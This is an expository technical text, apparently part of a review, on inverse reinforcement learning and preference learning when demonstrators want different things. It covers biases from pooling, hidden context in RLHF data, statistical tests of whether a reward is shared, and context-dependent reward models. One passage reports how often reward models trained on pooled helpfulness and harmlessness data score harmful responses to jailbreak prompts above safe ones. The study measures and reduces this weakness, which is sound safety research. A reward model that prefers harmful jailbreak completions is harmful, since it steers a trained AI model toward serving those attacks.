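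### Experiments with demonstrators who want different things

Most experiments on mixed demonstrations keep the dynamics fixed and vary the goals. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) gives the example of taxi drivers in Porto who take different routes between the same two places because some passengers want the fastest trip and others the cheapest.

Suppose that on such trips a toll road takes 20 minutes and costs 10 euros, a free road takes 40 minutes, and a third road takes 30 minutes and costs 5 euros. Half the passengers ask for the fastest route and half for the cheapest, so nobody takes the third road. The average trip takes 30 minutes and costs 5 euros. A soft-optimal model fitted to the pooled trips with one set of weights matches these averages by making all three roads equally attractive, so it predicts that a third of the taxis will take the third road.

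Snoswell and colleagues also propose a way to score a set of learned rewards against a set of true ones. It pairs them up, splitting rewards between partners where necessary, to make the total regret as small as possible. With a single learned reward, the score is the average regret over the true rewards, weighted by how common each is. This average can hide large differences in regret. In the two-room example, the score for the agent without randomness would be 0.4, although the agent has no regret in A and the maximum possible in B.

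*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested methods on demonstrators with an unknown number of goals and found that it was important not to underestimate or overestimate that number. Assuming a shared reward sets the number to one. The paper supports the concern about pooling only indirectly, because it is about how to fit several rewards.

In *Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards*, Freymuth, Becker and Neumann (2021) make the related argument that methods that encode only one behaviour generalise poorly when experts solve a task in several ways. But people with identical goals can solve a task in several ways, so varied behaviour alone is not evidence that their rewards differ.

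### Hidden context in preference data

More direct evidence comes from language models. Developers often train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare two responses and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The reward model usually gives each response a score u and predicts that a person will prefer response a to response b with probability σ(u(a) − u(b)). This is the soft-optimal demonstrator with two options and λ = 1.

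Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". It could be who made the comparison or which instructions they followed. They prove that if every pair of options is compared equally often, the learned scores rank options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option beats another. (The name comes from a voting rule.)

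Their example is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. If the information is worth −1 to 80% of users and +20 to the other 20% (invented numbers), its average value is 3.2. But 80% of users prefer answers without it, so the model learns to leave it out.

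The Borda count applies when choices are nearly certain, which is also where the pooled-fit approximation failed earlier. The pooled-fit formula averages the weights themselves, so it accounts for the strength of each preference, but it is accurate only when choices are random enough to show that strength. With soft-optimal users and λ = 1, the pooled score for the information is −0.34, because the 20% can't do more than choose it every time. With λ = 20, choices are noisy enough to show how strongly people feel, and the pooled score is 2.9, close to the true average.

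Siththaranjan and colleagues also identify a harmless case. If the hidden context affects every option in the same random way, the learned ranking generally agrees with the ranking by average value. But no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. In their simulation, each option has a number between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 are worth exactly that number, while each of the others is worth either twice its number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip. Every option's average value therefore equals its number, but the learned scores followed the Borda count, which ranks the option numbered 1 level with the one numbered 0.45.

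They then trained reward models on a public dataset from Anthropic. In half of its comparisons, people chose the more helpful and honest response, and in the other half the less harmful one. They measured how often the models scored a harmful response above a safe one when the prompt was a jailbreak, meaning it was designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. They also measured how often the models gave the higher score to the response that people judged more helpful.

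| Training comparisons | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

A curvature-weighted average would produce roughly this pattern. The harmlessness data contain almost no information about which ordinary response is more helpful (49.5% is no better than guessing), so the combined model's ranking of those responses comes mostly from the helpfulness data. On jailbreaks the two objectives conflict, and the combined model ends up about halfway between them.

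Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models that give each response a range of possible scores. With one version, the visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two together. Ranking responses by the low end of their range cut the preference for harmful responses to 13.4% in the best case, with helpfulness accuracy at 66.2%. Ranking them by their average score with the same model gave a harmful-preference rate of 32.1%, which was worse than the ordinary combined model's.

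Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe a further problem that arises when people write their own prompts. Medical experts are more likely than other users to prefer detailed, technical answers. They also ask more specialised questions, so most comparisons about specialised medicine come from them. The data share ρ_c in the pooled fit therefore varies by topic, and a lay user who asks a specialised question gets an answer suited to an expert. Assigning prompts at random would break the link between topic and type of user, but the model would still average people's different preferences.

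Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also give a language-model example of the problem with the tree-lined streets. Work-related prompts tend to get formal responses, so a reward model may not distinguish a general liking for formality from an expectation of it at work. If work topics and formal tone always occur together, no amount of such data can separate their effects. They recommend collecting comparisons that break the correlation, for example by varying one characteristic of a response while holding the others fixed.

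## Testing whether the reward is shared

A pooled fit returns weights even if the demonstrator wants different things in different contexts, so the shared reward assumption needs a separate test. Data from one context can't test it if every state-action pair can have its own reward, because any soft-optimal behaviour then fits some reward. In economics, Abbring and Daljord (2018) similarly note in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that data on states and choices cannot refute a dynamic choice model without further restrictions. A variable that changes future rewards but not current ones makes the model refutable, and a context that changes only the dynamics is such a variable.

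### Why two contexts can refute a shared reward

If two contexts share a reward, the formulas that recover it from each policy must agree for every state and action. This requirement usually gives more equations than unknown values, so there may be no solution. Cao and colleagues proved that if the contexts differ enough to identify a shared reward, either no shared reward fits both policies or exactly one does, up to a constant.

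The number of ways to fail is easy to count. With n states and k actions, two policies supply 2n(k−1) independent numbers. A reward has nk − 1 numbers apart from the constant. The difference is the number of restrictions that the policies must satisfy:

nk − (2n − 1).

The random problems from Rolland and colleagues have 18 states and 5 actions, so the number of restrictions is 144 − 89 = 55. Each further context adds n(k−1) restrictions, or 72 here.

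Contexts that are too similar to identify the reward can still be good for testing whether it is shared. The number of restrictions in this case is nk minus the rank of the identification matrix, so a lower rank means more restrictions. Two contexts with the same dynamics have rank n and give 72 restrictions, which require the two policies to be identical. In the investment model, a rank of 552 instead of 799 gives 7,448 restrictions instead of 7,201.

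Cao and colleagues also analyse a controller with a quadratic reward that controls a single number, such as a car's distance from the lane centre. Each policy confines the reward's three coefficients on squares and products to a line in three-dimensional space. The lines from two policies usually don't intersect, in which case no shared reward exists. Each policy also confines the two remaining coefficients to a line, but these lines lie in a plane, so they meet and show no conflict unless they are parallel.

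### Opposite preferences that pass the test

The two-room example has two states and two actions, which leaves one restriction. Adding the equations for switching and subtracting those for staying removes all the unknown values. The log-odds of switching, summed over the two rooms, must therefore be the same in both contexts.

The demonstrator whose weight on room 2 is 1.2 in context A, where switching always works, and −1.2 in context B, where it works half the time, still passes the test. In A, the log-odds of switching are 0.6 in room 1 and −0.6 in room 2. In B, they are −0.4 and 0.4. They sum to zero in each context, even though the demonstrator's preferences in the two contexts are opposite.

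The equations then have a solution, with D_A = 6 and D_B = 8 as the differences in value between the rooms. The fitted shared reward has these properties:

- staying in room 2 is worth 3.6 more than staying in room 1;
- switching out of room 1 costs 2.4 compared with staying there;
- switching out of room 2 earns a bonus of 2.4 compared with staying there.

This reward reproduces both behaviours exactly. In A, the prospect of reaching room 2 adds 0.5 × 6 = 3 to the value of leaving room 1, and subtracting the penalty of 2.4 gives log-odds of 0.6. In B, where half the attempts fail, it adds 0.25 × 8 = 2, so the log-odds are −0.4.

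The fitted reward predicts the wrong behavior in a context where switching never works. Room 2 then adds nothing to the value of trying to leave room 1, so the predicted log-odds of trying are −2.4, a probability of 0.08. The real demonstrator is indifferent to the attempt itself and tries half the time, whatever they think of room 2. Ten decisions would probably expose the error, because under the fitted reward the probability of five or more attempts in ten is below one in a thousand.

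*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) gives a similar example, in which a reward inferred from someone baking a cake in one kitchen may fail in another kitchen that offers new options.

The test cannot detect a difference between the true rewards if it is the sum of two changes, one with no effect on behaviour in A and the other with no effect in B, because a single reward can then fit the behaviour in both. Such sums span three of the four dimensions in which rewards can differ in the two rooms, and 35 of the 90 in the random problems. In the random problems, a difference must therefore satisfy 55 restrictions to go undetected, and an arbitrary one would almost certainly violate at least one of them. But real differences in preference are not arbitrary, and a simple reversal went undetected in the two rooms.

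### How features sharpen the test

If the only feature is "in room 2", one weight must determine all four log-odds, which leaves three restrictions. The first two are that, within each context, the log-odds in the two rooms must be equal and opposite. The third is that the weight must be the same in both contexts. The demonstrator satisfies the first two but fails the third, since A implies a weight of 1.2 and B implies −1.2.

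This division is useful for diagnosis. Let d_c be the number of independent directions in the weights that context c reveals, and d_U the number that all the contexts reveal together. Each context has n(k−1) − d_c restrictions of its own, and the comparison between contexts adds

Σ_c d_c − d_U.

If the model fails within a context, the problem can't be that the weights differ between contexts. The designer should first reconsider the features, the dynamics or the model of the demonstrator.

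The assumption that the reward depends only on the state can also fail in a single context, because most policies aren't consistent with any such reward. With 18 states and 5 actions, assuming a state-only reward in one context usually gives 55 restrictions, the same number as assuming that two contexts share an unrestricted reward.

Economists can get more restrictions by assuming they know the reward of an anchor action. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) counts the restrictions that follow from excluding a variable from the reward. Applying this count to two contexts gives n restrictions for each action whose reward is unknown, so the random problems have 72 restrictions instead of 55.

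The 17 extra restrictions test the anchor as well as the sharing. Suppose the demonstrator's weight on room 2 is 1.2 in both contexts, but the analyst assumes that staying has zero reward everywhere. The behaviour in A then implies a reward of 1.2 for switching out of room 1, while the behaviour in B implies 0.6, so the test rejects sharing even though the reward is shared. A short feature list can cause the same false rejection, so a test with few features is more sensitive but its failures are harder to interpret.

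### Fitting each context alone

Before comparing contexts, a designer should check that the demonstrations within each one can be pooled. *Pooling Data across Markets in Dynamic Markov Games* (Otsu, Pesendorfer and Takahashi, 2015) presents tests that compare the choice probabilities in each market with those in the pooled data. The tests were designed for competing firms but also cover a single decision-maker, so a designer could treat each driver as a market. The tests rejected pooling when applied to the US cement industry.

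These tests compare behaviour rather than rewards, so they shouldn't be used across contexts with different dynamics. The driver at the junction would fail just by braking earlier on ice, even with the same reward.

The next step is to fit the weights in each context separately and compare them only in directions that both contexts identify. Suppose a driver's weights are (−1, −20) in both summer and slush. The data from each season determine only one combination of the two weights, and that combination differs between seasons. If the software returns the shortest weight vector that fits, it gives about (−0.9, 0) for summer and (0, 0) for slush. The difference comes entirely from directions that the data don't determine, so it isn't evidence that the driver's preferences changed. A strong prior can instead hide a real difference by pulling both fits towards the same values.

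For unrestricted rewards, it is safer to compare how well the separate fits predict behaviour than to use Skalse and Abate's distance between them. That distance ignores only changes that are harmless under one set of dynamics, but each fit can contain changes that are harmless only under its own dynamics. Two fits of the same shared reward can therefore be far apart.

### Comparing pooled and separate fits

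Let ŵ_c be the best weights for context c alone and w̄ the pooled weights, both fitted without a prior. The likelihood-ratio statistic is

2 Σ_c [ log p(D_c|ŵ_c) − log p(D_c|w̄) ].

The statistic can't be negative, because separate weights always fit at least as well as shared ones. If the weights are shared and there is enough data, it follows a chi-squared distribution with Σ_c d_c − d_U degrees of freedom. In the two rooms with one feature, this is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the statistic exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time when the weights are shared. With 200 decisions in each context, split evenly between the rooms, the demonstrator with weights of 1.2 and −1.2 produces a statistic of about 22.

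Detecting a smaller difference takes far more data. If the weights were 1.2 and 0.8, the designer would need about 2,700 decisions in each context to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Summer and slush alone provide no test at the junction because they leave no degrees of freedom (1 + 1 − 2 = 0), so the pooled fit could reproduce the behaviour of a driver whose skid penalty was 20 in summer and 40 in slush. Adding a damp road, with a 7% risk of skidding after late braking, gives one degree of freedom. The reward fitted to the summer and slush trips predicts late braking on 32% of damp trips, but if the driver's skid penalty on the damp road is 20, they brake late on 65%. With 100 trips on each road, the gap in log-odds is more than four standard errors. But the test can't identify which road has the unusual penalty, because changing the penalty on any one of them could explain the conflict.

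Testing many restrictions at once reduces the power to detect any one violation. With 55 restrictions, the statistic averages 55 when the reward is shared, and the test rejects at the 5% level only if the statistic exceeds about 73. The chi-squared approximation is also poor for actions that the demonstrator rarely takes. Otsu and colleagues offer a bootstrap alternative that keeps the number of visits to each state fixed and redraws the actions from the pooled probabilities. To test for a shared reward, the designer would redraw the actions from the policy that w̄ predicts in each context, refit the weights, and count how often the statistic is at least as large as the observed one.

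Errors in the estimated dynamics don't shrink with more demonstrations unless the demonstrations also improve the estimates. Suppose the weight on room 2 is 1.2 in both contexts and the designer has estimated the success rate of switching in B from 100 separate attempts. The standard error of that rate is 0.05, which adds an error of about 0.08 to the weight inferred from B. With 200 decisions per context, this added error hardly matters, because the difference between the weights already has a standard error of 0.52 from noise in the choices. With 10,000 decisions per context, that standard error falls to 0.07, and a test that ignores uncertainty in the dynamics will reject shared rewards too often. The bootstrap should therefore redraw the dynamics as well as the actions.

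With enough data, the test will reject even a good approximation. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that human behaviour differs detectably from data simulated from the standard models. A designer with a very large dataset should therefore look at the size of the prediction errors as well as whether the test rejects.

A failure to reject is weaker evidence than a rejection. In their 2015 draft, Otsu and colleagues say that data can be pooled if the tests don't reject, but in the abstract of the version published in 2016 they treat non-rejection only as supporting evidence. The published wording is safer here, given what passed the test in the two rooms.

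### Predicting a held-out context

The designer can also leave out one context, fit the weights to the others and predict what the demonstrator will do in the omitted one. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* similarly scores learned rewards under dynamics in which the learner never observed the expert. It could measure the true reward each policy earned because the tasks were simulated. With a real demonstrator, the designer has to compare predicted actions with actual ones.

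A wrong prediction in a held-out context is evidence against a shared reward only if the demonstrations from the other contexts determine the behaviour there. The designer can check this with the transfer condition from Rolland and colleagues.

A held-out context that closely resembles a training context provides a weak test, because even a wrong reward that reproduces the training behaviour will predict well there. The impossible switch was a stronger test because it separated the reward for trying from the value of arriving. Noise in the fitted weights can affect predictions more in such an unfamiliar context, so the designer should repeat the prediction with many bootstrap fits and check whether the observed behaviour falls outside the range of predictions.

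### Other reasons for a failed test

Wrong dynamics are the easiest explanation to check, because the demonstrations record what happened after each action. If cars skidded on 20% of late-braking trips when the model predicted 10%, the designer should correct the model before drawing conclusions about the driver. It is harder to check what the demonstrator believed, for example whether a driver had seen the ice.

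An unknown discount factor causes a similar problem. Estimating it from the same choices uses up a restriction that could otherwise help test whether the reward is shared, and may still leave several possible values. In a three-state example from Abbring and Daljord, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 explain the same choices under one restriction.

The demonstrator may also have chosen from different options than the learner assumed. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging keeps them from noticing a cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both infers a preference for flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. If the same shopper notices both packets in another shop and buys the cheaper one, the two choices appear to reveal opposite preferences.

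Freedman and colleagues measured the effect of a robot misjudging a human's options, using four grids where a simulated human demonstrated a route past lava. The robot left out some possible routes, included extra ones, or did both. Regret is relative to a robot that knew the human's real options, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

| Routes the robot assumed | Best route available to the human? | Mean regret |
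|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, but regret reached 24.7 in one case in the last row. In the worst cases, the human chose the best of several bad routes, but the robot's list of alternatives contained only better routes, so it inferred that the human wanted long routes through lava.

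In a more realistic case, a single wrong assumption led to a regret of 0.666, a third of the reward for reaching the goal. The human considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed that the human had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that assuming too many options may be safer than assuming too few. The table supports this when the human has access to the best option. Assuming extra options doesn't help with the peanuts, where the robot's mistake was to include a packet the shopper hadn't noticed. Asking the demonstrator which options they considered would be more reliable, and Freedman and colleagues propose that robots check their assumed options with the human.

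Demonstrator error can also produce a conflict. If the demonstrator is only less careful in one context, the designer can give each context its own temperature and repeat the test. This removes one restriction from the test for each context after the first, so with one feature the designer can test only whether the weights have the same sign. More complicated errors may be impossible to separate from preferences. Skalse and Abate cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner that favours simple explanations cannot infer both the reward and the demonstrator's way of deciding from a single dataset.

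Missing features often leave a pattern in the prediction errors. If a model predicts the wrong speeds because it has no feature for schools, its errors will cluster around schools on a map. The designer can then add the product of speed and school as a feature, refit the shared weights and see whether the conflict between towns disappears. Because the designer found the new feature by looking at errors on the old demonstrations, it should be tested on new ones, preferably from a town where the schools don't have trees.

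## Letting the reward vary with context, and what that costs

Sometimes the contexts still conflict after the designer has corrected the dynamics, allowed for carelessness and added the missing features. The most likely remaining explanation is that the demonstrator wants different things in different contexts, so the learner has to let the weights vary. Fitting each context separately is the extreme option, and it ignores whatever the contexts have in common. Several models let the weights vary while still using some of what the contexts share.

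### A common reward with small deviations

Li and Burdick (2017), in *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis*, assume that people have stable likes and dislikes and change them as little as possible for a particular task. Someone crossing hilly ground, for example, finds the same slopes tiring whatever the destination. In a linear version of this model, context c has the weights

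w_c = b + δ_c,

where the baseline b is the same everywhere and δ_c is the context's own deviation. The learner chooses the baseline and all the deviations together by minimising

Σ_c [ −log p(D_c|b + δ_c) + (ν/2)|δ_c|² ].

A very large penalty ν gives the pooled fit, and a penalty of zero gives separate fits. The demonstrator in the two rooms has a weight on room 2 of 1.2 in context A and −1.2 in context B. With ν = 5 and 200 typical decisions in each context, the learner infers 0.89 and −0.54. Both are too close to zero but have the right sign, while the pooled weight of 0.44 has the wrong sign in B.

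Li and Burdick's own version uses neural networks instead of weighted sums. They tested it on ten random terrains, with up to 16 destinations in each and up to ten paths to each destination. Sharing a baseline brought the learned rewards much closer to the true ones. Of the four penalties they tried, the Huber penalty worked best on average. It grows with the square of a small deviation but only in proportion to a large one, so it tolerates a big change at a few places, such as the destination. (Their printed formula makes a reward more probable the further it is from the baseline, so anyone implementing it needs to reverse a sign.)

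Li and Burdick's results on real people are much weaker. Patients with spinal cord injuries sat on a force sensor and shifted their weight in directions that a physician called out. Of the 100 reported correlations between a learned reward and the ideal reward for the instruction, 41 are negative and none exceeds 0.5. The learned rewards may be poor, or the patients may have been unable to move as instructed, and we can't tell which from the correlations.

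With this penalty, the learner can also miss real differences in reward between contexts, because deviations appear only when no single set of weights fits every context. For the driver whose skid penalty was 20 in summer and 40 in slush, the weights (−1.11, −42.2) fit both seasons exactly, so the learner would set both deviations to zero and keep the wrong weights.

### Weights that follow measured context variables

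A baseline with deviations has little to offer in a new context, where the learner can only fall back on the baseline. If the designer has recorded what distinguishes the contexts, the weights can depend on those records. Belogolovsky and colleagues describe each context by a list x_c of k numbers and set

w_c = M x_c,

where M is a table with d rows, one for each feature, and k columns. Suppose the driver at the junction loses 20 points for a skid when alone and 40 with a child in the car. Let x_c be (1, 0) for a driver who is alone and (1, 1) for one with a child. The first column of M is then (−1, −20), and the second is (0, −20), the change that the child makes.

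The learner looks for the table that minimises

average over c of max over π of (M x_c)·[ μ_c(π) − μ_c(expert) ].

The loss is the reward that the expert appears to lose by not following the best policy under the current table, M. It is convex in M. At each step, the learner takes a demonstration from one context, finds the best policy for the current weights and compares that policy's feature totals with the expert's. It then adjusts each column of M in proportion to the corresponding context variable, so a trip without a child changes only the first column. A table of zeros would also bring the loss to zero, so the learner rescales M to length 1 after each step.

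Belogolovsky and colleagues prove that, after T steps, the loss is within about √(dk)/((1−γ)√T) of its minimum. Learning a reward that depends on k context variables therefore takes about k times as many steps as learning a shared one with the same guarantee. If the entries of M are restricted to positive numbers that sum to 1, a variant of the method has a bound that depends on dk only through its logarithm, but the driver's penalties would fit that restriction only if the features were redefined.

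They tested the method on hospital records of 14,591 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The seven context variables included age, weight and whether the patient was on a ventilator at the start. The learner had to predict which of five dose ranges of a blood-pressure drug the clinicians chose for patients it had not seen. The figures are the same in the version that Belogolovsky and colleagues published in 2021:

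| Method | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Reward weights linear in the context | 45.2% |
| Copying the clinicians with a neural network | 73.1% |
| Reward weights from a neural network | 83.7% |

Belogolovsky and colleagues conclude that physicians tailor treatment to the patient. This is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because none of the three methods fits a shared reward to the same states and features. Two earlier methods they cite reached 80% and 79% on similar data, which leaves a gain of about four points. The network also had roughly 350 million parameters, compared with 35,035 in the linear table, so it could have benefited from flexibility unrelated to context.

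The linear model may have done poorly because its seven variables don't include a constant. Without one, it can't represent a reward that is the same for everyone. A designer who uses this model should put a 1 at the start of x_c, as in the example with the child. The shared reward is then the special case in which every column of M except the first is zero, so the likelihood-ratio test can compare the two models.

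Even a good linear fit can be wrong outside the range of the data. With the number of children as the second variable, the table gives a skid penalty of 60 points for two children, whether or not that matches the driver's preferences.

### A few ingredients in different proportions

If the features are numerous, a full column of weights for each context variable is expensive. Many of the ways in which rewards differ may come from a few underlying concerns. Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton, in *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a household robot that learns to load a dishwasher and later to set a table. Breaking a glass is bad in both tasks. They write the weights for each task as

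w_c = L u_c,

where the q columns of L are reward ingredients common to all tasks, and u_c lists how much of each ingredient task c uses. A penalty keeps most entries of u_c at zero.

The tasks arrive one at a time. For each new task, the algorithm

1. fits weights ŵ_c to that task's demonstrations alone;
2. estimates the curvature H_c of the fit by simulating paths and measuring how much their feature totals vary;
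3. chooses u_c to minimise (ŵ_c − L u_c)ᵀ H_c (ŵ_c − L u_c) plus the penalty;
4. updates L to suit all the tasks so far.

The curvature in the third step is important because it sets how heavily the algorithm penalises errors in the weights. If the demonstrations don't constrain some combination of weights, H_c is zero in that direction, so the penalty there is zero and the ingredients learned from other tasks determine that combination instead. The algorithm never has to return to old demonstrations, because ŵ_c and H_c summarise them.

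Mendez and colleagues tested this on two sets of 100 simulated tasks. In one, with 217 features, an agent moved around a grid of coloured objects, and each task assigned its own values to some of the colours. With enough tasks, the method recovered rewards more accurately than fitting each task alone. It was also more accurate than the nonlinear method of Levine and colleagues if it recomputed u_c with the latest ingredients. It took 17 seconds per task, compared with 1,008 for the nonlinear method. Each learned ingredient shown in the paper represents the areas around objects of one, two or three colours, which fits tasks that differed in their colour values.

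The evaluation used new random layouts, so the learned rewards had to work where the agent had seen no demonstrations. But Mendez and colleagues built the tasks from a few colours and used their knowledge of the tasks to choose q, the number of ingredients. A designer with real demonstrators would have to choose q by checking predictions.

### Low rank in behaviour

Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the common ingredients in the demonstrators' behaviour. Their demonstrators share one environment but have different rewards, like commuters who weigh speed, price and crowding differently. For demonstrator i and a reference action a₀, they assume that

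log π_i(a|s) − log π_i(a₀|s) = u_i·B(s,a),

where B(s,a) contains q numbers common to everyone. This doesn't follow from rewards built from q ingredients, because soft-optimal planning is nonlinear, and Tran and colleagues call it an approximation. Its advantage is that the left-hand side comes from observed choices, so a designer can check the assumption against data.

The model uses one person's choices to make up for missing evidence about another. For example, it can predict what a commuter would do at a station she has never used from the choices of commuters with related tastes who have used it. This works only if the people who visit a state differ from each other in enough ways. If everyone at the station cares only about speed, their choices don't show what a commuter who cares about price would do there. Tran and colleagues tested this by deleting observations from the demonstrators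 who contributed most to one direction of variation in taste. The errors grew mainly in that direction, and more than when they deleted the same number of observations without targeting it.

Their largest comparison had 128 simulated demonstrators with 500 decisions each. The table gives the correlation between learned and true rewards in states that a demonstrator had not visited but others had:

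| Method | Highway | Four rooms | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ingredients | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Each demonstrator alone | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Four clusters of demonstrators | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

The method was also 4 to 13 times faster than fitting each demonstrator alone with the same reward formula, because it solved the most computationally demanding equations once per ingredient. In the recommendation task, Tran and colleagues then changed which items the system offered, so that users had to leave their favourite topics. The method's performance did not fall measurably as users spent more time in unfamiliar states, while two rival methods lost over 17 percentage points for each additional tenth of their time that users spent in those states.

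These are strong results for filling gaps in the data, but the other demonstrators don't resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping. They all act under the same dynamics, so shaping leaves each person's behaviour unchanged. Tran and colleagues remove this ambiguity by assuming that, in each state, a known weighted average of the action rewards equals a known number, the same for every demonstrator. An economist's anchor action is a special case, and a wrong average could mislead the learner just as the wrong anchor did in the two rooms. The experiments can't reveal this risk, because the researchers adjusted the true rewards to satisfy the assumption before computing the correlations.

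### Clusters of demonstrators

The four-cluster method in the table assumes that every demonstrator has one of a few rewards. This is the ingredient model with a single 1 in each u_c and zeros elsewhere. It would suit the taxi passengers who want either the fastest trip or the cheapest, if nobody recorded which. With g clusters, the probability of the demonstrations from context c is

p(D_c) = Σ_j ρ_j p(D_c|w^(j)),

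where ρ_j is the share of contexts in cluster j. The learner can fit this by alternating between two steps. It calculates how likely each context is to belong to each cluster, and then refits each cluster's weights, counting every context by its probability of belonging.

Clustering did as well as common ingredients on the highway task but much worse on the other two, where the simulated demonstrators' tastes varied along four continuous dimensions. Clustering approximates each person by the nearest type. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also point out that clusters with distinct rewards don't share information. Even if the demonstrators in every cluster dislike skids equally, the learner has to discover this separately for each cluster.

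When the dynamics differ between contexts, the learner must compute p(D_c|w^(j)) with the dynamics of context c. Otherwise it could put the same driver in different clusters in summer and winter.

### Inferring the task from one demonstration

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu et al., 2019) replaces the list of features with a neural network reward, r(s,a,z), that depends on a hidden variable z. A second network estimates z from one demonstration, so the training demonstrations don't need task labels.

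Without an extra term in the training objective, the reward network could learn the same reward for every value of z. Yu and colleagues add a term that measures how well the second network can recover z from the behaviour that the reward produces. A reward that didn't depend on z would score badly on this term, because the behaviour would contain no information about z.

They tested the method on simulated robots with several goals. After showing one demonstration of a new goal, they changed the dynamics, either by moving a barrier in a maze or by disabling two legs of a four-legged robot. They then trained a new agent on the inferred reward. The table gives the true return, where higher is better:

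| Method | Maze with moved barrier | Robot with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | −5.4 | 331 |
| Reward with inferred z | −9.0 | 153 |
| One reward for all goals | −29.1 | −76 |
| Best copied policy | −28.6 | −28 |

The third row directly measures how much pooling hurts performance when goals differ. Yu and colleagues describe the result as an "average" reward, and in the maze it did no better than copying. The inferred reward did much better, although the robot with disabled legs still achieved less than half the expert's return.

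All the training demonstrations came from the same dynamics, so a difference in behaviour could only reflect a difference in goals. If the barrier had also moved during training, the second network could have used z to encode the barrier's position, and the learner might have mistaken a detour around it for a preference for detours. Any model that infers the context from behaviour without being given the dynamics can make the same mistake.

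### Features that absorb the context

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues keep the preferences fixed and let the context change the features. In a simple version of their stove example, a calibrated feature multiplies the original one by a factor that depends on the context:

φ′ᵢ(s,a) = gᵢ(x_c) φᵢ(s,a).

The reward w·φ′ is then the same as a reward on the original features with weights wᵢgᵢ(x_c). Each weight can grow or shrink with the context, but if wᵢ is zero, feature i has zero weight in every context.

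Demonstrations depend only on the product wᵢgᵢ(x_c), so doubling gᵢ everywhere and halving wᵢ fits them equally well. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by learning the calibration gᵢ separately, from questions about one feature at a time, and rescaling it to run from 0 to 1. Once the calibration is known, every context again provides evidence about the same d weights. They learn these weights from comparisons between states, though they say demonstrations could also work.

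The experiments used a simulated robot arm that carried a block, a cup or a utensil. The comparison method trained one representation on up to 50 different rewards at once, in the hope that it would also learn the effects of context. When context affected one feature and each method had 100 training questions, the calibrated features predicted new preferences up to 15% more accurately than the comparison method after five to ten further questions. The advantage was smaller when context affected all three features and each method had 300 training questions.

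The first comparison favours calibration, because the simulated user knew which feature to ask about and spent all 100 questions on it. The rival method had to split its 100 questions across 50 training rewards, with two for each. But people often know that heat matters for the stove and not for the laptop, and calibration uses that knowledge. The study's 12 participants rated features calibrated with 25 answers above uncalibrated ones. The ratings rose again with 50 answers and then levelled off.

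### What the extra weights cost

The simplest measure of the cost is the number of weights to learn. With d features and k context variables, a shared reward has d weights and a reward that is linear in the context has kd. If M has rank q, it is the product of a d × q table and a q × k table, so there are about q(k+d) numbers. (The exact count is q² lower, because the learner can mix the ingredients and undo the mixing in the coefficients.) The sepsis records, with 5,005 features, show how far apart these can be:

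| Model | Formula | Sepsis records |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | d | 5,005 |
| Linear in the context, rank 2 | 2(k+d) | 10,024 |
| Linear in the context | kd | 35,035 |
| Separate weights for each patient | md, for m patients | about 73 million |

More demonstrations can make up for more weights only if they provide evidence about all the weights. At the junction, each context gives one equation. Suppose the designer has recorded the driver alone in summer and with a child in slush. The log-odds of braking late are 1.8 and −2, the same as in the example where one set of weights fitted two different skid penalties, so these trips give no evidence that the child matters.

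Now add trips alone in slush, where the log-odds are 0. If the child can change only the skid weight, there are three unknowns and three equations:

−2w₁ + 0.01w₂ = 1.8 (alone, summer)

−2w₁ + 0.1w₂ = 0 (alone, slush)

−2w₁ + 0.1w₂′ = −2 (with a child, slush)

The first two equations give w₁ = −1 and w₂ = −20, and the third then gives w₂′ = −40. The third equation can be solved because the trips without the child supply the time weight. If the child could also change the time weight, the third equation would have two unknowns, and more trips without the child would not help. The designer would also need summer trips with the child.

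If each context has its own free weights, demonstrations from other contexts can't resolve the ambiguity in its reward. They can help only to the extent that the model makes contexts depend on the same unknowns. If context c reveals d_c independent directions, the sum of d_c over all contexts must be at least d to identify a shared reward, and at least kd to identify one that is linear in the context. Even these totals may not be enough, because two contexts may reveal the same direction.

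Common ingredients with unrecorded context variables have a stricter requirement, because every new context brings q new coefficients. Across m contexts, the sum of d_c must be at least

q(m + d − q).

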